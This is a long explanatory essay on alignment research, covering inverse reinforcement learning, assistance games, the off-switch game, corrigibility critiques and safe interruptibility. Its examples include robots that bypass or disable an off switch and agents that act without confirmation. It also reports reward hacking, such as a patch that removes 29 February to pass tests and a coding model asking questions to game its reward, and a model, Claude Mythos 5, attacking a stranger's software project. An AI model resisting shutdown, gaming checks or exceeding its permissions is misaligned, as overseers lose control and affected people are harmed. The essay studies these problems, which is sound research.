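Suppose that the grid allows only the two routes, that each step subtracts 1 point, and that both routes end at the same goal. If the person didn't care about the vase, the direct route would have a reward of −2 and the detour −4, and the model would give the direct route a probability of e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 88 percent. But the person took the detour nine times in ten, so its reward must exceed the direct route's by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The detour loses 2 more points to steps, so breaking the vase must carry a penalty of about 4.2 points. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits the behaviour, because it makes the two routes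 equally likely, and the ten observed walks are about 40 times less probable under it than under the fitted reward.

With many features, a program finds the weights by repeated adjustment. It raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the observed paths than in the paths the model predicts, and lowers it for any that is less common, until each feature is equally common in both.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes for the rest that shared 78.8 percent of their distance with the routes drivers took. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4 percent. The method worked for its original purpose, on a problem with a complete map, a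 known destination and a short list of things a driver might care about.

### From taxi routes to human values

Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". When a bridge closes, a program that merely copies a driver has no example to follow, but one that has inferred what the driver dislikes can plan a new route, possibly a better one than the driver would have planned. This made IRL attractive to people who worried about powerful agents. An inferred reward seemed to let a machine pursue human goals with superhuman planning. Copying people would never let it surpass them, and a hand-written reward might lead it to pursue something its designers had not meant. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues started from the same hope when they proposed assistance games, which build on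 IRL.

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on separating what people want from how well they pursue it. A taxi driver who takes a slow road may like the view or may have missed a turn, and a machine acting on the driver's behalf must distinguish the two explanations.

### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and lapse. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

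(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who competently pursues a reward function R acts the same in every situation as a person who wants the opposite but is systematically bad at getting it.

In the vase example, suppose the negated person gains 1 point from each step and 4.2 points from a broken vase, so the direct route is worth 6.2 points and the detour 4. This person is also anti-rational, choosing paths with probability proportional to exp(−reward), and so still takes the detour 90 percent of the time. A second room helped to distinguish the vase from the draught, but it doesn't help here, because the original person and the negated one would behave identically in that room too. A robot that mistook the original person for the negated one would break vases in an attempt to help.

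Armstrong and Mindermann began with the more general point that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If a machine has no information about the planner, then whatever it does, some possible reward would make its loss at least half the largest loss any policy could incur. Results of this type are common in machine learning, and the usual solution is to prefer simple explanations, but they showed that, surprisingly, this doesn't help here.

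They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Negating the pair adds only two minus signs to the program, so the two versions are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler still. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do at each moment and assumes they greedily maximise reward, so that even their mistakes count as what they wanted. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form.

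A believable account needs much more detail, because it must specify how people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include that difference and many others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from such cases that the believable account is longer than the absurd ones, though they conjecture this rather than prove it. The negated pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because it requires only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to the length of a program.

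The argument rules out learning values from behaviour only if nothing is assumed about how people make mistakes, and every practical method assumes something. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers usually prefer better routes, which excludes the possibility that drivers are trying to avoid their destinations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and hoped that a few would be enough. This noisy-choice assumption is too crude, though, because it treats mistakes as random when many are systematic. If someone puts off a medical appointment every week for a year, the assumption leads to the inference that they care little about their health, and more weeks of data only strengthen that inference.

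This argument appeared more than two years before GPT-3, and it applies in full to a robot that learns by reinforcement. IRL therefore had a serious fault as a general way of getting human values into machines before the shift to language models, which helps explain why researchers stopped expecting it to solve alignment. The shift made the fault less urgent by supplying another source of the same information.

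### What language models used instead

The taxi model needed a map of every road segment. Nobody has such a map for human life in general, but language models needed only text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats pretraining as a form of imitation learning, and text is unusually informative about why people act as they do. A recording of someone missing a turn shows a car going the wrong way, whereas a written account is likely to mention that the driver was tired and annoyed.

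Writing is behaviour too, so the formal argument still applies to it. Someone could consistently write the opposite of what they want. Inferring people's wishes from their writing requires assuming that they mostly mean what they say, but this is far safer than assuming that they mostly do what is best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann observed that people often agree about who is being irrational, and concluded that people must share normative assumptions. Those shared judgements appear throughout the training text, for instance in advice columns and apologies. A model has to reproduce them to predict the text well, so developers never had to write them down. But absorbing these judgements does not guarantee that a model will act on them, as the security incidents of 2026 showed.

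The other substitute, the reward model used in RLHF, is closer to IRL than it looks. The usual rule for fitting it to pairs of answers, given in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), is the maximum-entropy formula with two paths, so a lead of 2 points gives an 88 percent chance of being chosen in both cases. Reward models share IRL's assumption that people choose noisily but without systematic error. When the judges in OpenAI's 2019 experiments favoured copied sentences, apparently because copying was quick to check, the reward model had to treat the shortcut as a preference. Still, a judge who picks the better of two answers is responding to a direct question, which leaves less to guess than a year of missed appointments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*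 (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews language-model alignment as a whole from the standpoint of IRL.

### Recovering what a model was trained for

Researchers can also apply IRL to language models. An auditor, for example, might use a finished model's outputs to infer what the company rewarded during training. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They tuned each model with a known reward for avoiding toxic language, then tried to reconstruct that reward from outputs alone. To do this, they trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen model to score the tuned model's harmless outputs above toxic outputs from before the tuning.

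The reconstructed rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or not with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. On one benchmark, tuning with them reduced toxicity about as much as tuning with the original rewards. The smaller model's chance of producing toxic text fell from 12.4 percent to 6.7 percent with the original reward and 6.2 percent with the reconstructed one. The larger model's fell only slightly, from 23.7 percent to 22.2 and 22.3 percent respectively.

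The old ambiguity also appeared. The team saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight of those for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength because a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable for someone who wants a useful reward, but it doesn't help an auditor find out which one the company used.

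A larger problem for auditing is that the experimenters knew what they were looking for. They chose toxic and harmless examples because they had trained for toxicity. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to guess the relevant property before using the method to test that guess. The method could help confirm a suspicion, but it is much less likely to reveal a goal that nobody had thought of.

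Agents make it harder again to separate goals from mistakes. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, its actions were consistent with indifference to the maintainer, but also with a model that would have spared a real person and had wrongly concluded that this one was simulated. Inferring a reward from the commands alone could not distinguish these explanations. Unlike with a person, though, investigators can replay the same moment to a model with different information, as the researchers who studied this attack did.

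### Learning from demonstrations without a check

Most recent work on IRL for language models has a more practical aim. No program can check whether an essay is good, but developers often have examples of good essays. They can train a model to imitate these examples word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning, but then the model never learns from its own attempts. With IRL, developers can infer a reward from the examples and use it to train the model on its own attempts.

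*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does this with a contest in which one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer next to an expert's and has to say which is the expert's, or declare a tie. The critic gets 1 point for being right, the policy gets 1 point when the critic picks its answer by mistake, and both get part of a point for a tie. If a tie gives the critic 0.55 points, for example, its best strategy is to declare one whenever it is less than 55 percent sure. Without this option, a critic facing an excellent policy could only guess, and its guesses would make the reward random. The mathematics is the same as for the taxis, in that the reward rises for what experts do more often than the policy and falls for what the policy does more often.

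The first three rows of the table show the percentage of correct answers. The last row shows the percentage of poems that GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred to the human original.

| Task and model size | Untrained | Imitation | Learned critic | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
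| Mathematics, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | None exists |

On the number puzzle, the critic worked nearly as well as a real check. In mathematics, it produced a little over half the improvement that a check did. Poetry is the only one of these tasks that has no check, and there the critic did far better than imitation, though another language model scored the poems. Training on poetry was also less stable, with rewards that swung up and down. Without a store of old answers for training the critic, the policy cycled through the same set of tricks to fool it.

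Fanconi and colleagues wanted a reward that also shows where an argument goes wrong, so their critic can score every token of the reasoning. A critic trained only to tell experts from the model might just learn to recognise the experts' style. They therefore count the model's own reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and add expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors to the bad examples. The resulting reward beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though this counts the best of three versions of the reward in each case, which somewhat favours the method. In grade-school mathematics, one 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8 percent, compared with 70.1 percent from imitation. Using the reward to pick the best of 16 attempts added up to 17.4 points. But the method relies on comparing final answers with the expert's, which is effectively an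 automatic check and wouldn't work for an essay.

*rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for steps of reasoning, gives a practical reason to recover a reward even if the aim is only to match the experts. Developers can combine the recovered reward with others, such as one for brevity. In principle, they could add a penalty for damage in the same way.

### Long tasks that no program can check

Agentic RL often needs rewards of this sort. *CM2* (2026) notes that realistic tool-using tasks often have no result that a program can verify. A customer-service agent may have to calm someone down, find out what they really need and change a booking, but only the booking change is recorded in a database. IRL could also help detect unwanted behaviour that nobody listed in advance, though its recent users haven't exploited this. For example, people who fix a calendar program don't normally delete the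 log files on the way. If a model did, a critic that compared complete records of the work, instead of final answers, could detect the departure from what experts do.

However, *CM2* solves its problem without IRL. It breaks down what the agent should do at each turn into yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers by citing evidence in the transcript. Developers can read such a checklist and find and change a bad item. Cai and colleagues concede that they can't extract a stable set of standards from their critic, which may prefer very different answers at different points in training. Replacing a checklist with a critic would give up the designer-written reward that agentic RL had restored.

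Good demonstrations of long tasks may also be hard to find. Good answers to written questions are abundant online, but full records of skilled people working with software for hours are probably much rarer, and those people make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tests learning from imperfect demonstrators with a small arithmetic exercise involving five tools. Each demonstrator can use only one tool properly and writes "unknown" in place of the others, so a learner has to combine skills from several demonstrators to use all five. The paper nevertheless warns that learned rewards can inherit systematic errors from the demonstrations. The exercise is also far simpler than a task requiring hundreds of commands in a sandbox, and the larger experiments by Cai, Fanconi and their colleagues trained models of at most 8 billion parameters to answer single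 questions.

So agentic RL gives IRL a plausible use but hasn't yet made it necessary. The best case for IRL is a task with many good examples and standards that nobody can put into words, because a checklist would miss what matters. Elsewhere, checklists and human comparisons are easier to correct. The technique has also become less ambitious. Cai and colleagues derive their reward to make expert answers more likely, and their critic rewards the policy for answers that pass as an expert's. A model that found a better method than the experts' might receive a lower reward. Rewarding resemblance to experts doesn't fulfil the early hope of a machine that understood what people were trying to achieve and could then do it better than they could.

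## Uncertainty about the reward: assistance games and the off-switch game

If a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour and then competently pursues a single guess, a mistake in the inference can do as much harm as a mistake in a hand-written reward. In 2016 and 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a design in which the machine stays uncertain about the reward and treats what people do, including switching it off, as evidence about what they want.

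### A reward that only one player knows

The underlying model is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here, s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, which it updates as it watches the person act.

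Assistance games correct two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the reward it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot earns reward when the person gets coffee. Second, IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but the most efficient way to do a task is often a poor way to teach it.

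An example with paperclips and staples shows why. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person's best choice, ignoring the robot, is to make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9, and if it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

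Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single-agent problem with θ as part of the hidden state can represent any such game, so the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. They also proved that once the robot is on its own and can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as if the average of its belief were the true θ. Uncertainty about the reward therefore changes the behaviour of a machine that maximises expected reward only while the machine can still learn more about that reward.

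### One decision and an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this to a single decision. A robot has a plan but does not know U, the plan's value to a person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the plan and waiting for the person's response. The person knows U and either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

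Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A person who never errs will stop the plan if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person errs with probability e, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, and deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

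This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43. With a less reliable person, the robot does best to switch itself off.

A confident robot is more worrying. If its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so it defers only if e is below about 0.18. Above that, it expects to do more good by bypassing the switch.

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring | Robot defers if e is below |
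|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Deferring is still better at 99 percent confidence, though the advantage shrinks to 0.2.

A constant error rate is a simplification, since people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the person approve the plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. At β = 5, the person wrongly stops the +10 plan 12 percent of the time but lets the −20 plan through only 2 percent of the time. Deferring is worth 7.9 to the robot that is 90 percent confident, so it defers. At β = 10, deferring is worth only 6.3, and the robot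 acts without permission.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The term π′(U) measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the plan's true value. The last term is the loss the robot would expect if it were switched off at random. The robot therefore has reason to defer only if it is uncertain about the plan's value and the person's choices carry information about that value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool meets neither condition, and people would not want it to let the child switch it off.

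Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that proposals for shutdown generally greatly reduce performance.

### The written reward as evidence

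Most designers of reinforcement-learning agents wrote a reward instead of leaving the machine to learn it from scratch. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, extended the same idea to them. A written reward shows what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and is weak evidence about anything else. Their model assumes that a designer with the true reward w* picks a written reward w̃ with probability

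P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over true rewards. Any two true rewards that would have led the designer to write the same reward function fit the evidence equally well.

Suppose the designer of the vase robot tested it only in empty rooms. The written reward gives 0 for breaking a vase, but −20 or +20 would have produced the same behaviour in those rooms. If the robot considers all three equally likely and plans using their average, the direct route is still worth 43.1 and the detour 33.0, so it breaks the vase. If it plans for the worst of the three, the direct route is worth only 23.1, so it takes the detour.

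Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested such worst-case planning on small maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava, which the written reward did not cover. Their robot mostly avoided the lava, even when it received only 50 raw measurements for each cell and had no label for lava. It did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and targets, partly because the classifier could misclassify lava as a target.

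One difficulty is that the planner needs a reference point, much as an impact measure needs a baseline, because "worst" is meaningful only in comparison with something. Of the reference points the team tried, the average behaviour in training worked best. The robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. The team expected that asking the designer would be a better use of the uncertainty. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes nothing about the possible true rewards except that a program can start with a prior over them and approximately update it.

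### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The theorem assumes that the machine has no internal faults, but an off switch is most valuable when it does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the machine calculate the risky action's possible values as 2 and 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever it believes about the person's wishes and whatever the person says.

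Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the machine has no incentive to obey it. In 5 percent of cases there is a loss of 50, which averages to 2.5 over all cases and exceeds everything the person can gain in the other cases. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the machine can find a course of action in which the command never reaches it. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, rather than on the correctness of an entire prior and reward function.

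*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also proposes replacing a single reward with several separate ones, ranked in a strict order so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a safety reward.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a dispute over whether ignoring some shutdown commands was desirable, as Milli and her co-authors thought, or a flaw, as Carey did. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli's group showed that when people make mistakes, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every instruction. That is true if the machine has inferred the preferences correctly. A person reaching for an off switch usually suspects that it hasn't, so Carey's objection seems more relevant to safety.

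### Misheard answers

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, showed that a small chance of error in the human's answers can undo the result even when the machine reasons correctly. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Rob learns her true preference. If her answer is misleading with probability e, because the line is bad or she is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2 percent.

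This limit is much stricter than the 18 percent in the earlier example, although both machines are 90 percent confident, because a bad booking would lose Alice only 5 on average, whereas the bad plan in that example was worth −20. One could therefore reply that Rob stops asking only when little is at risk, or that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake. Neth accepts that this reasoning looks fine if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the scheme was attractive because designers can't write down the right reward, and they may find the right prior just as hard to write down. A machine with a strange prior could be equally sure about a plan that turned the sky permanently orange.

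Neth's other objection is that some machines might prefer to act without the information. The off-switch theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to go without the information, since evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a real machine should expect to make some errors. This is a sound objection to the claim that a machine is guaranteed to ask, but it is little help in estimating how often a well-built machine would refuse.

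### Private knowledge and repeated questions

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether its own deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

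| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to 7/4. The machine's best policy is therefore to act without permission in some cases, even though the person is perfectly rational.

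The machine could fix this by revealing what it knows. A person who knew both facts would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the machine could always defer. But Garber and colleagues found that partial fixes can backfire. In some games, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication makes the best machine defer less. This matters for coding agents because an agent may have read thousands of lines that its user will never see, and a one-line request for approval conveys very little of that.

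*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines games that last many rounds. If someone rejects the first proposal and says "shut off", a robot with other plans to propose does better to skip a turn and continue. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because a command to shut off then means that no other plan is worth waiting for. People also make more mistakes about long plans than about single steps, so the robot should ask about small steps, but then it asks constantly. When the plan in the off-switch example has a 90 percent chance of being good, asking a perfect judge adds only 2 points. If the interruption loses more points than that, the robot acts without asking.

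The post partly defends the approach. A robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless, and the disobedient robots in these examples mostly pause or try something else instead of carrying out the plan the person rejected. That behaviour could prevent many disasters, but it is less reassuring once the robot has learned all it can about a person's preferences. If it is sure that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may treat a request for chocolate as a quirk and ignore it.

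### Where a language model could keep its uncertainty

All these results concern a machine that assigns an explicit probability to each value the plan might have and uses those probabilities to calculate what to do. An engineer could find that distribution in the program and widen it. A language model has no such component, and its next-token probabilities are not beliefs about what the user wants. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the usual architecture for language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

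A language model can write that it is 60 percent sure what a user wants, but training may not have linked that statement to what the model does next. Claude Mythos 5, for example, said when asked that an attack would be harmful, and attacked anyway. In the off-switch game, a robot with that belief would have stopped, because the game assumes that the robot acts on its beliefs.

Developers could instead put the uncertainty into the training score. For instance, they could train several reward models on the same human comparisons and look at where they disagree. Suppose three such models score one answer 3, 3 and 3, and another 6, 6 and −1. The second answer has the higher average, about 3.7, so training on the average favours it. Training on the lowest score would favour the first answer, and would apply the cautious planning of inverse reward design to text.

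Using several reward models could keep a language model from learning answers that score well by accident, but reward models trained on the same data may share blind spots. The finished language model also does not retain the disagreement between them, because training only makes some answers more likely and others less. To defer in the sense of the off-switch game, the model must also behave differently when it could learn more, for example by asking a question.

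### An assistant that does not know the blueprint

For almost a decade, researchers could solve assistance games only on a small scale. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, in which a robot had to work out which recipe a person was cooking, but by its own account was far from handling the real world. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs had more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

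In their game, based on Minecraft, a person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells while an assistant helps. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point when either does so incorrectly. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are legal at any moment.

The team first trained the assistant from scratch with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, and the shared score also depended on the person's moves, so it mainly learned that building loses points. Even with adjustments to the reward and the training, it built only about 7 percent of a house. One adjustment scored the assistant only on its own blocks, which the team warned could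 be dangerous because an assistant might then prevent the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero extends the game-playing program AlphaZero and separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A single network outputs a policy, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next move. A tree search uses the last two to simulate what might happen after each action. In the same test, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the simulated person's building moves from 200 to 158. After training, it did equally well without the search, so the network's policy had retained most of the search's benefit.

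The simulated person also had to be realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted their actions badly and built too fast. Models that only imitated the recordings built too slowly because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with search matched people well, and the team used it as the simulated person to compare training methods. In a separate study, real people rated some of the assistants from 1 to 5.

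| Assistant | Share of house built | Simulated person's building moves | Rating by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next move | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

People were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the others itself. The theory predicts this behaviour, since breaking a block is evidence about the blueprint.

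The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero. The imitating assistant learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, and the team did not test a full version of RLHF, which was hard to apply to single moves. AssistanceZero also trained on thousands of games in which a program knew the blueprint and scored every block correctly. Specifying what people want is easy for a house of blocks but hard for most other things, and this training avoids that problem. The experiments measured helpfulness and did not include an off switch. They do show that uncertainty about an enormous number of goals no longer makes the computation infeasible. However, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) still described provably optimal learning for such games as an open problem.

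### Training models to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to train a language model this way, though they did not try it. A second language model would play a user with a hidden task, such as writing a program that passes certain tests. After the assistant and the simulated user exchanged messages, a third model or the tests would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. RLHF usually rates one answer at a time, so a clarifying question looks unhelpful. Here, the assistant could be rewarded several messages later for asking one. Fooling the simulated user would not help the assistant, because the judge would know the real task.

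This would work without anyone writing down a belief over rewards. The training would hide a different goal in each conversation, and a policy that asked useful questions would score better on average. PPO's failure in Minecraft suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning may not find such a policy from scratch. But a pretrained model can already predict well what people tend to want, which PPO had to learn from a noisy signal.

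Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models more directly. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, a calendar and tasks, and labeled each tool's effect. The model was supposed to propose any action that could not be undone, such as deleting an event or sending an email, and wait for confirmation. A program replayed the tool calls to check for violations. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters deleted items or sent emails without confirmation 94 times on the main test, despite instructions to ask for it.

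Training on correct examples raised this model's success on such tasks from 53 to 99 percent and taught it to confirm before using the tools it had trained with. But the habit depended largely on the names of those tools, and much of it disappeared in an online shop with unfamiliar ones. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. No version learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

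These models had learned to ask for confirmation before certain actions, regardless of how uncertain they were. In the off-switch game, asking is worthwhile when the answer might change the decision. A confirmation rule applies even when the model is 99.9 percent sure, which wastes some of the user's time but does not depend on the model's confidence being justified. The rule is closer to Carey's small module than to an assistance game, though a learned habit is much harder to verify than a module. The training failed on the ambiguous contacts, which were a better test of uncertainty. All of these models were small, and larger ones might do better.

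A model can also game the reward by asking questions, as Cursor's coding model did when it asked for clarification to avoid risky edits. A developer who rewards questions needs to know whether the answers change what the model does.

### A fixed check as a certain reward

In agentic RL, a program often scores the model with tests that someone wrote in advance. Inverse reward design would treat those tests as evidence of what their writer wanted in the cases the writer had considered. The usual training algorithm treats them as the definition of success, so it takes a proxy as certain, as training did on the grid. If a patch stops the calendar from crashing on 29 February by removing that day, and the tests don't detect this, the patch gets the same advantage as a real repair.

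RLHF never entirely avoided this fault, since a reward model is also a proxy. Its drift penalty was a partial remedy, which some agentic methods retain. Automatic checks are also more accurate than reward models within their scope, but on long tasks they may not cover things like the log files. The training process treats the reward as certain, but the trained model does not necessarily do so.

A more basic reason the remedy is absent is that most sandboxes contain nobody to ask. Under the 2016 theorem, a machine that can learn nothing more about the reward should act on its average estimate, so even an ideal assistant in such a sandbox would behave as if it had no doubts.

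Scores of 1 and 0 make the problem worse. Suppose a user asks a model to delete "the old backups", which could mean either of two folders, and the check accepts only one. Of four attempts, two guess correctly, one deletes the wrong folder and one stops to ask. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training discourages asking as much as deleting the wrong folder. In the off-switch game, a bad plan was worth −20 and stopping was worth 0. Here both are worth 0, so any guess with a chance of success has a higher expected score than stopping.

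Pretraining data contains many conversations in which careful people ask before deleting things, so a pretrained model begins with some tendency to do the same. Researchers could test whether training against fixed checks weakens this tendency by counting the questions the model asks on ambiguous tasks before and after that training.

The claim that fixed checks restore the fault without the remedy is therefore mostly right about the usual set-up, but a developer can change that set-up. Suppose a simulated user answers the question, so the fourth attempt succeeds, and deleting the wrong folder scores −2. The scores become 1, 1, −2 and 1. The question gets an advantage of +0.58, the same as a lucky guess, and the wrong deletion gets −1.73. Over many attempts, guessing scores lower on average than asking, because some guesses fail.

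The result would still depend on the simulated user. If that user always answers correctly, the model trains with e equal to zero. A model that had learned to rely on approval would then go ahead even when real users had approved something without reading it.

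## Safe interruptibility: learning that ignores interruptions

A robot in an assistance game accepts an interruption because the interruption is evidence about what people want. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposed almost the opposite, an agent whose learning ignores interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had written the right reward, and worried that human interruptions during training would distort what the agent learned from that reward.

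"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its designers still want the boxes carried. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable the button that people use to stop it.

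### Interruptions as forced actions

Orseau and Armstrong began by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. When an operator presses the button, a separate interruption policy, such as "go back indoors", takes over:

INT(π) = θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π

Here π is the agent's ordinary policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I is the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the button then works. The learning algorithm treats an interruption as if the agent had decided to go indoors.

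The ordinary policy is safely interruptible if interruptions make no difference to it in the long run. More exactly, for any I and any π_INT there must be a schedule for θ, rising to 1, under which

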